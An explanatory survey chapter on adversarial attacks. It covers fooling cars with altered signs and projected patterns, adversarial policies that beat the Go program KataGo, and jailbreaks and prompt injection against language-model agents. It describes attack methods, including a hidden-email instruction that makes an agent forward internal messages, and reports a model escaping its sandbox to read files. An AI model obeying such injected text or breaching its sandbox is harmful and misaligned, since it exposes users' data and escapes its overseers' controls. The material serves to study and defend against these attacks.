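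In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) at Harman, a car electronics company, tested adversarial signs on a production car. They had no access to the internals of the car's sign-recognition system, so they used their own classifier to generate about 1,500 altered speed-limit signs and relied on the attack transferring to the car. They showed the signs on a television screen, photographed them from different positions, and kept those that most reliably fooled a second classifier. They then chose a final set by hand and printed it at full size.

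About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car on a test track, and did so on almost every lap. The researchers counted a sign as a failure if the car ignored it. They also saw an unexpected result, in which a sign made the recognition system freeze for about a minute, and counted this as a success.

The first large test on commercial cars came several years later, in Wang, Xie and colleagues' *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). The researchers tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, which made five functions to attack. The researchers tried to hide signs from these functions with three published attacks, including the improved version of Eykholt's. They computed each attack on two substitute models, which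 gave 30 combinations of function, attack and substitute model. They tried each combination three times on the roof of a car park, driving at 5 mph on sunny afternoons.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognised the sign every time. The other two both involved the same car and hid the stop sign from it on all three attempts. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on models the attacks had not been made for. The published rates were a poor guide to which attacks would work. Eykholt's attack had the lowest published rate, 18.9%, but produced one of the two successes, while an attack with a published rate of 89.8% never worked.

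The two averages measure different things. The original papers generally reported the share of video frames in which an attack worked, while Wang and colleagues checked whether the driver saw the correct sign on the display when it mattered. Their measure is stricter and closer to what a driver would care about.

The low rate also partly reflects how few signs they tried. They made one sign for each combination of attack, substitute model and sign type, 12 in all, while Morgulis and colleagues selected theirs from about 1,500. An attacker who can screen many candidates, and perhaps try them on a car of the same model, should do better than 6.67%.

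### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues think a major reason for the failures may be that many cars keep a sign in memory after detecting it. To test this, they showed each parked car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory in every trial. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these cars kept it until they had passed the sign's position.

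This makes a sign much harder to hide. Suppose the car has m chances to detect the sign as it approaches, and the attack hides the sign with probability p each time. If the chances are independent, the attack hides the sign throughout with probability

pᵐ

If p is 0.9 and m is 10, this is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An attack with a 90% chance of working at each moment would fail on about two approaches out of three, because the car stores the sign after a single detection.

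Memory has the opposite effect on false signs. If the car mistakes a pattern for a sign with probability q at each chance, the probability that this happens at least once is

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

When q is 0.1 and m is 10, this probability is about 65%, so a weak attack can have a good chance of success if it only has to work once.

The number of chances is m = d/(vt), where d is the distance from which the car can detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to register a sign. At 30 mph, a car covers 30 metres in about 2.2 seconds, so it would have ten chances if each took 0.22 seconds. A slower car has more chances, and the cars in the car-park test took about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph. The low speed may have made hiding a sign harder than it would be on a road.

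The assumption of independence is also questionable, because consecutive frames look much alike. If all ten chances succeeded or failed together, the probability of hiding the sign would stay at 90%, and the probability of faking one would stay at 10%. Real cars are probably somewhere in between. Each of the 30 combinations gave the same result in all three attempts, which suggests that success depended more on the match between pattern and car than on luck.

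Wang and colleagues used a version of these formulas, with a different success rate for each range of distances, to reassess the published attacks. When the attacker had full access to the detector, Eykholt's attack hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average. It worked in every frame between 25 and 30 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, so a car would probably detect the sign before reaching it. When Wang and colleagues allowed for memory, they estimated a success rate of 6.6%.

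Another attack has one version that hides signs and one that fakes them. They estimated that hiding succeeded 45.1% of the time and faking 87.6%, whereas counting frames had made hiding look about three times as successful as faking. On models that the attack had not been made for, the estimates were 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for faking.

Memory can't explain all the results from the real cars. One car resisted every attack despite showing no sign of memory, and the car that was fooled did have it. The simplest explanation for many of the failed attacks is that the patterns did not transfer well to the cars' detectors.

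The test also covered only hidden signs, so it did not measure how well the cars resist false signs or attacks like Eykholt's original one, which make a system mistake one sign for another. Whether attacks of that last kind succeed would depend partly on whether a car lets a later reading replace an earlier one.

### False distances

More recent work has attacked the way cars estimate depth. Many vehicles and robots use two cameras side by side. Software finds the same point in both pictures and calculates its distance from how far it has shifted between them. Nearer objects shift more. If a surface has regular stripes, the software may match a stripe in one picture with its neighbour in the other. If the correct shift is 20 pixels and the stripes are 5 pixels apart, an error of one stripe could give a shift of 25 pixels, making the surface seem 20% closer than it is.

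In September 2026, the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* described an attack by a team led by Sara Rampazzi. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The system in the vehicle behind judged part of the first vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Even a small pattern could have this effect if it was in the right place. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models.

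Rampazzi's team also developed defences. One makes conventional software recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing the wrong match, and another changes how the AI models respond to such patterns. They tested the defences in simulation and with a real vehicle at a controlled site. They wanted to fix the cause of the error instead of training the models on more examples of confusing patterns.

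### Whether real attackers would bother

Physical attacks are possible but unreliable against the cars that researchers have tested. Researchers also disagree about whether anyone outside a laboratory has a reason to use such attacks.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) argued that the stop sign attack was a poor example of a security threat. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Designers of self-driving cars have to prepare for missing signs anyway, because signs sometimes blow over. Gilmer and colleagues therefore saw no obvious benefit in a classifier that resists tiny perturbations but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs.

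They also looked for a real product that someone would want to attack using changes that had to be undetectable, and found no convincing case. They found plenty of people attacking machine learning systems in other ways. Spammers design images from scratch to get past filters. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind the obvious changes.

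In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) came to a similar conclusion from evidence about security in practice. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident that came from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. They then studied a security company's detector for phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data, and a small sample of the rest used tricks known for decades.

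Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The first- and third-place teams needed 320 and 608 queries, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The researchers argued more broadly that an attacker will choose the working method that takes the fewest resources, including expertise and time. But they acknowledged that they could not prove that real attackers never compute gradients.

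The evidence since then has mostly supported the sceptics. Nature (2024) reported that worries about altered stop signs had "never materialized outside the laboratory". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about systems that detect intrusions into computer networks, where attackers normally can't see the model or query it freely.

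Others still consider the danger serious. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) calls adversarial examples a "huge threat" to tasks such as recognising signs and detecting vehicles. The best argument for this view is that there are more and more targets and reasons to attack them, so past attacks are a poor guide to future risk.

The number of targets has grown. Wang and colleagues found that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States offered sign recognition. Their two successful combinations also show that an attacker can sometimes hide a stop sign from a car reliably without access to its software. But many of these systems only display signs to a human driver, who can still see the real sign. Attacks become more dangerous as cars act on signs without a driver's attention.

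The evidence on incentives is more mixed. A bag over a stop sign hides it from everyone, so someone is likely to notice and remove it. Stickers that look like graffiti might affect only automated cars and stay up longer. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack can last longer and be easier to deny, but this matters only to an attacker who needs those advantages. An attacker who wants a false speed limit can also put up an ordinary speed-limit sign.

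People who want to avoid recognition have a clearer motive. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), a researcher at the Def Con security conference in August 2026 demonstrated an attack on a licence-plate camera system, aiming to let people opt out of tracking. One specialist's demonstration doesn't show that such attacks are common. But if a specialist can design a pattern that others can copy, most users will not need the expertise that Apruzzese and colleagues count as part of the effort an attack takes.

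Part of the disagreement is about definitions. If an adversarial example is any input designed to make a model fail, spammers have used them for decades. The sceptics' claim is narrower, that they find no evidence of attackers who use gradients. That is only partly reassuring, because attackers can search by trial and error instead, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out.

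There is no documented case of an attacker causing a crash this way, and easier methods remain available. But the lack of recorded incidents is weak evidence that attacks don't happen, since a car that misses an altered sign may appear to have made an ordinary mistake. Motive matters less for errors in depth perception, because Rampazzi's team found that these can happen without an attacker, for example when a car encounters the regular stripes of a fence.

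## KataGo: a superhuman Go program that an amateur could beat

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all of its liberties, the empty points next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu published in 2019, normally plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program that beat KataGo in 97% of games but lost to novices. A strong amateur on the team then studied that program's games and beat KataGo himself.

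### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo has a neural network that takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before choosing a move, KataGo searches ahead. It follows a promising line of play to a new position, runs the network on it, and uses the result to update its estimates for the moves that led there. Each of these steps is called a visit, and more visits usually mean stronger play.

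The network learned from games that KataGo played against itself. It was trained to predict the winner and the moves that the search preferred. The improved network made the search stronger, which produced better games to learn from. Training the 2022 version took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics chip. Wang and colleagues estimated that this version was about as strong as a top-100 European player without any search, and that with 4,096 visits per move it was much stronger than the best humans.

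### Training an opponent

An adversarial policy is a way of playing that makes a particular opponent perform badly. Researchers had already found such policies against simulated humanoid robots, but those robots performed worse than people, so they might have been vulnerable because they lacked skill. Testing KataGo avoided this problem because it plays Go at a superhuman level.

The attacker could only make legal moves. Its access to KataGo was gray-box, so it could run the network on any position but could not see the parameters. The training went as follows:

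1. Start with a network that has random parameters.
2. Play many games against a frozen copy of KataGo. When searching ahead, use KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. Train only on the adversary's moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
4. When the adversary wins often enough, replace KataGo with a stronger version, and later increase KataGo's visits.

The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It left a few stones scattered inside KataGo's territory. A human would count these stones as dead, but under the computer rules in use they stopped the territory from counting. KataGo passed as if it were far ahead, the adversary passed too, and KataGo lost. When Wang and colleagues prevented KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

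They then repeated the training against the patched program and got an adversary with a different strategy. Training this adversary took about 2,220 V100 days, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The table shows the new adversary's results against KataGo without the patch.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
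| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so either could easily be off by ten percentage points. But the adversary won most games even at 10 million visits, a search that takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to nearly anyone who plays Go regularly. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It also played over 2,300 games against the public on a Go server, which ranked it at around 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

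### The encircled ring

The adversary first places a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary surrounds the ring from outside. It then fills the ring's last liberties and captures the whole group, which is usually enough to win the game.

The danger is easy for people to see. In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189 with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

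Wu thinks the network learned a way of counting liberties that works when a group branches like a tree but fails when it closes into a ring. This could happen if, for example, the network passes a count from stone to stone and the count comes back around the ring. He defended this theory in a discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 online post, by pointing out that KataGo solves similar problems without a large ring but consistently fails when there is one. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed the ring or broke it. The network's internal activity was similar in the earlier layers but differed sharply in a few parts of layer 26. That fits Wu's theory, though it doesn't show what the network is computing.

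### The amateur's games

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's game records and used it without a computer's help. He is one level below the top amateur rank, according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*. FAR AI, the research institute that several of the team worked for, lists his results on its page *Human games*. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot that was then the strongest on its server. In the other game he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another Go program, each at 100,000 visits per move.

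Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, a head start with which a professional could expect to beat any opponent. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone handicap when he beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026. According to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞's report *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), those two stones put him 18.5 points ahead at the start of the deciding game, which he won by 11.5 points. He had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. The programs and conditions differed, but the comparison gives an idea of how large an advantage the ring strategy provides.

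### An attack through distribution shift

KataGo's network receives the true position of every stone, unlike a classifier shown an altered photograph. The attacker cannot alter this input directly and can influence the positions KataGo has to judge only by choosing legal moves.

In the earlier notation, P is the distribution of positions in KataGo's games against itself, and Q is the distribution in its games against the adversary. Distribution shift usually happens by accident, but here the attacker chooses Q. Write W(v, a) for the probability that program v beats opponent a. The measure of robustness is then

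min W(v, a), with the minimum over all opponents a

If players take each colour equally often and get fair compensation for moving second, a perfect player would score at least 50% against anyone. KataGo at 4,096 visits scored 2.7% against this adversary, so its lowest score across all opponents is no higher than about 2.7%.

In theory, idealised self-play ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but a real program encounters only the positions that its own style of play leads to, and large rings of stones are normally very rare.

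The passing attack gives the clearest evidence that unfamiliar positions are the problem. Just before the end of these games, KataGo's network predicted on average that KataGo would win by about 135 points, but it lost by 86. The adversary's network, which had trained on such games, predicted the score almost exactly, so a neural network can learn to judge these positions. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo's network misjudged them because they were so unlike those in its own games.

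If that also explains the ring attack, adding rings to the training data should fix it. From December 2022, KataGo's developers tried this by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with a ring attack under way. By May 2023, the new network, playing without search, won 94.1% of games against the original adversary, according to FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the defended networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

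### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested three defences, including later KataGo networks that had more of this training. All three mostly stopped the original adversary. The table shows how newly trained adversaries did against them.

| Defended program | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
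| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversary in the second row made larger, oblong rings. Another adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits without using rings. It set up positions in which KataGo needlessly let it capture two stones. KataGo then needed to recapture one stone, but a rule against repeating an earlier position made this illegal, so a group of the adversary's stones that should have died survived. This "gift attack" was much less effective when KataGo searched more. Pelrine could reproduce it only at one visit per move.

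The second defence was adversarial training in rounds. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each adversary it trained on, but the final adversary still won 42% of games, using 26% as much computing as the defended program. A separate adversary that had never played the intermediate versions won 81% at 512 visits with less than 5% of the computing. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence made attacks harder.

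Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network processes the board in small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this might lead KataGo to learn a local rule that fails on large groups. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly. The new program learned entirely from its own games and won two of three games against professionals, but it had the same weakness. Even the original adversary, which had never played it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. This counts against Wu's suggestion, although a much deeper transformer might do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) found that a network combining both designs cut the "attack probability" against an adversary program from 70% to 24%.

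Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play, because a program that plays only against itself is seldom pushed to explore strange positions. *GARIP* (2026) tested a change to self-play that ties the learning program to a running average of its past versions. On Connect Four, Othello, Hex and Animal Shogi, it measured how often a newly trained opponent could beat the resulting program. The change helped in games where ordinary self-play cycles, meaning that new versions lose to strategies older versions could beat. In a game without such cycles, ordinary self-play produced the program that was hardest to exploit. These games are much simpler than Go, so the method may not work for KataGo.

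Like image defences, each defence against learned attackers needs testing with attackers trained specifically against it. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tried 432 attackers, each with different training settings, on six defended systems that had learned by trial and error. The strongest 5% of attackers against one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another.

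### Does greater capability bring robustness?

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be an especially favourable case for the view that AI systems will become robust as they become more capable, without special effort. KataGo is far better than people on average, and its attacker has only a limited set of legal moves. Playing well also doesn't inherently conflict with being hard to exploit, whereas adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures. If great skill and simple defences are not enough in Go, they are unlikely to be enough in messier settings.

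More training and more search make KataGo harder to exploit, but they have not removed the weakness. A version from about a quarter of the way through training, playing without search, lost every game to a program that played random legal moves. The finished network did much better against such crude attacks. Wang and colleagues also took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing mistake at 1,600 visits, and at 500,000 visits it chose a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, KataGo did not find a correct move even with a billion.

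Whether a program that loses to an amateur counts as superhuman depends partly on what the word means. KataGo's results against ordinary opponents were superhuman, but they did not reveal the ring problem during years of use by professionals and enthusiasts.

A more serious limit is that all this evidence comes from one game. The other programs that people have beaten with ring attacks also play Go, and most or all of them learned in much the same way as KataGo. Programs for poker and Stratego have used methods designed to approach an unexploitable strategy, and may be more robust. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) found weaknesses in agents trained with five different algorithms to play poker and other games. But its attacker could remove moves from the victim's options, which is a much greater power than playing legal moves, and the agents were far simpler than KataGo.

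The adversary also practiced extensively against an opponent that never changed. A company could limit access to its system, or update it whenever someone found a new attack. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known attack takes relatively little computing. In their nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. Attacks may come to require less, however. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which game-playing agents fail, without training an adversary.

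Limiting access to a program would also not prevent attacks developed against other programs from working on it. The original adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without training on either. These rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat these programs by ordinary play. People who had learned the ring strategy used it to beat FineArt, whose code is not public.

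## Chatbots and agents: hostile inputs in language

KataGo's attackers could only make legal moves, but people attacking a chatbot can type whatever they like. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and repeatedly predicts what comes next. An agent is a program that also connects the model to tools for sending emails, running code or using a web browser.

### What carries over from images

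A language model represents text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can raise a pixel value by one step out of 255 but can't adjust a token in small numerical steps, so the small steps of projected gradient descent have no direct equivalent in text. Researchers have still adapted gradient-based searches to text, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the NIST taxonomy.

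There is also no agreed way to say that a change to a text is small. Adding "not" to a sentence changes one word and reverses the meaning, while a paraphrase can change every word and preserve it. Often the attacker has no original text to stay close to anyway. The worst-case loss then becomes

E max ℓ(f(u, t)), with the maximum over every text t that the attacker could supply

Here u is the rest of the model's input, and the average is over the tasks that people give the model. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible passages of 100 tokens. Nobody can test them all, so, as with images, failing to find an attack doesn't prove that none exists.

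The loss ℓ is also harder to define. An image classifier fails when it returns the wrong label, but a language model often fails by doing something its developer has forbidden. A program can detect some of these failures, such as an agent deleting a file, but deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement.

Vassilev and colleagues report that some attacks work across many different requests, and that some also transfer to models other than the one they were developed on. Attackers can therefore practise on a model with public parameters before they try a closed one.

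### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In NIST's terms, a jailbreak is an attack by a system's main user to get around restrictions on the model's output. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party puts instructions into material that the model will process, such as a web page or a document. NIST also uses the term "direct prompt injection" for when the user's text overrides the instructions of the company that built the application. From here on, "prompt injection" means the indirect kind.

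A jailbreak usually serves the user, who may want help with something harmful. NIST added "misuse" to its list of attackers' goals to cover this case. A prompt injection often harms the user instead. It can stop an agent from using one of its tools (an attack on availability), make it give a false summary (integrity) or make it leak private data (privacy).

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a language model released that September, gives the example of an email with hidden text that tells an agent to forward a company's internal messages. If the attack works, an agent asked to summarise the inbox forwards the messages as though the user had requested it. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand people without knowing anything about them.

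### One channel for instructions and data

A conventional database program can receive commands separately from data, so a customer's name stays a name even if it looks like a command. A language model receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and the text of a web page as one sequence of tokens, and each can affect the output. According to Vassilev and colleagues, combining instructions and data in this way makes indirect injection possible.

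Developers can put markers around the web page to label it as data. But the markers are also tokens, and the model has only learned to treat the text between them differently, with no guarantee that it will do so every time.

A rule to disregard every instruction in a document would also make agents much less useful. A user may want an agent to fill in a form according to its notes, or to install a program by following its manual. The agent has to distinguish these instructions from an attacker's, but the difference depends on what the user wanted, which may not be clear from the instructions' wording. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

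### Gaps in safety training

Language models first learn from an enormous range of text. Developers then train them to refuse certain requests, using a much narrower set of examples. One hypothesis is that a model may answer a request it should refuse when its general training prepared it to handle the form of the request but its safety training included nothing similar. Vassilev and colleagues call this mismatched generalization. For example, a model may be able to answer questions in a less common language even though few of its safety examples were in that language.

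If the hypothesis is right, these jailbreaks exploit distribution shift. P is the distribution of requests in safety training, and Q includes forms that the training missed. This is a covariate shift, because a harmful request is just as harmful in another form and the correct response is still a refusal. As with the rings in Go, the attacker chooses Q. Developers can add examples of a form to the training once they know about it, but this may do little for forms nobody has thought of.

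Some jailbreaks seem to have a different cause. Developers train models both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can look for cases where these aims conflict. These can occur in familiar kinds of text, so broader safety training would not necessarily remove them. Companies seldom publish their safety training data, so outsiders find it hard to tell which explanation fits a given failure.

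### What each defence can guarantee

Developers can train a model on known attacks, much as they do in adversarial training for images. They can also train it to prioritize the system prompt over the user's instructions, and the user's instructions over text from outside sources. Training can make attacks succeed less often, but it guarantees nothing about inputs that differ from the training examples.

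Another approach is to add filters, separate classifiers that inspect the model's input or output. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can fool filters too, and that a filter may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, 1% of attacks get past both when their errors are independent, but 10% do when they miss the same attacks. Anthropic's coding agent has one filter for incoming data and another for outgoing actions, which should make shared errors less likely but can't rule them out.

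SmoothLLM uses the voting idea from randomised smoothing. It makes several copies of the user's text with random changes, runs the model on each and combines the answers. This multiplies the computation required and can make the answers worse. As with images, a certificate would cover only one kind of change, and most attackers can write something completely new.

Limits on an agent's actions can guarantee that some attacks fail, however the model responds, as long as the surrounding software enforces the limits. If an agent that processes strangers' emails has no way to send anything, no email can make it send out the user's files. But the software can have flaws. An outside tester found that Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, had used a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident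 low severity.

Limits on an agent also make it less useful, and they don't stop an injected instruction from distorting a summary. One compromise is to divide the work between models with different permissions, so that the model reading untrusted text cannot take sensitive actions. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers plan for injections to succeed sometimes, because no current defence stops every attack.

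### Injection filters on unfamiliar text

Filters can suffer from distribution shift themselves. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested seven detectors that label a text as an attack or as harmless before a language model receives it. Developers usually score such detectors by F1, which combines recall, the share of attacks that the detector catches, with precision, the share of its alarms that are real attacks:

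F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One detector scored above 0.98 out of 1 on test data similar to its training data, but it blocked about a third of the harmless security-related texts that Shire and Kim had taken from public collections.

A detector gives each text a score and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold, so a higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more missed attacks. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for the three detectors they had trained. No threshold gave any of them an F1 of at least 0.95 while blocking no more than 10% of the harmless security texts. Even at the most favourable thresholds, the detectors blocked between 23% and 28% of these texts on average.

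Adding harmless texts that resemble attacks to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on test examples made in a similar way, but most of the false alarms on texts from outside sources remained. Shire and Kim think the detectors may have learned surface patterns that often accompany attacks, though they have not established this. If they are right, these patterns resemble the non-robust features of image classifiers.

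Changes of subject caused detectors to miss attacks and to block harmless text. One detector caught nearly all attacks in other settings but only 43.5% of those in computer code. In legal text, another caught as many attacks as before but also blocked 25.2% of the harmless examples.

Shire and Kim deliberately chose difficult texts, so their figures don't show how often detectors block everyday messages. But even a low rate of false alarms can be a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose an agent processes 10,000 documents, ten of which contain an injection, and its detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless documents. It will block about ten attacks and 100 harmless documents, so about ten in every 11 alarms will be false. The study may overstate how many attacks detectors catch in practice, because its attacks were fixed in advance and did not adapt to the detector.

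### How often jailbreaks succeed

Anthropic first measured how Fable 5.1 responds to plainly harmful requests without jailbreaks, which is the nearest equivalent to clean accuracy. The requests covered 16 subjects in seven languages. The model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of them without a system prompt, and to 99.53% with the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app. These figures depend on what the graders counted as harmful. For example, they counted some answers that discouraged illegal drug use as harmful because the answers included practical details.

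Anthropic hired outside testers to try jailbreaks against the safeguards that stop Fable 5.1 from helping with cyberattacks. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. It got no working attack program from Fable 5.1 alone, but four sessions produced one after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Another company, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing it could turn into a weapon. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan got useful information for two of 200 queries.

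These results cover only cybersecurity, and people with more time or luck may do better. Anthropic doesn't expect its filters to be perfectly robust, so it also rates how serious a jailbreak is by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Anthropic has found no evidence of a jailbreak of Fable 5.1 that reaches the highest level of severity.

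### How often injections succeed

The broadest comparison of models comes from a benchmark that Gray Swan created with AI developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. People in public contests had tried to plant instructions that would make agents leak data, delete files or spend money. Gray Swan selected 1,804 of these attacks that had worked on several models and tested them in 37 scenarios.

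A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 1.0%, compared with 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 6.5% for Claude Fable 5. The most resistant model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic published these figures, but Gray Swan ran the tests, with Anthropic's injection filters switched off.

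Because the benchmark uses existing attacks, it can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic therefore also reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that trains on the same scenarios it is later scored on. The table shows the results for Fable 5.1, including a separate test of web browsing with attacks by professional testers. The last two columns show results with Anthropic's injection filters on, which in the browsing test included the filter on actions.

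| Test | Attempts per scenario | Success rate without filters | Success rate with filters | Scenarios with any success, with filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original Shade | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

Shade can attack repeatedly, an advantage that real attackers usually lack because they seldom know the exact set-up and each failed attempt may alert someone. Repetition does not guarantee success, though. If each attempt had an independent 9.26% chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed in every scenario, but nine of the 40 coding scenarios withstood the original Shade even without filters. The absence of successful attacks in the browsing test is encouraging but not conclusive, because the attacks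 had been developed against an older model and a true success rate of up to about 2.7% could plausibly produce no successes in 110 scenarios.

In the coding test, a safeguard against malicious users made the product more vulnerable to injection. When Anthropic's filter against cyberattacks flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead of Fable 5.1, so the coding results largely describe the older model. Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the stronger Shade's attempts, including every one that succeeded, which means that nearly nine in ten of the attempts it handled succeeded. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but those requests had not triggered the filter and may have been less dangerous.

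A low success rate can also reflect a weak attacker. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, Anthropic reported that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding test had failed. Shade, a stronger attacker, usually succeeded against the later Opus 4.8. The Decoder reported that attackers given 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded against Opus 5 only 2.0% of the time. The figure rose to 4.8% in the Fable 5.1 system card, after Gray Swan added 670 attacks and the test set-up changed.

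Agents that operate a computer through its screen seem to have become better at resisting attacks. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards. Seven months later, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, although the tests may not have been identical.

Anthropic has since released several models. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports progress in the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5. In November, Anthropic announced the successor to Fable 5.1 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A model can get better at resisting injection without getting better at resisting misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection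 test. But in tests of agents without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison.

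## The rebuilt ImageNet test: measuring distribution shift

Accuracy can also fall without an attack. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original methods as closely as they could. Every classifier they tested did worse on the new images, although these came from the same sources and showed the same kinds of object.

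### A second test from the same recipe

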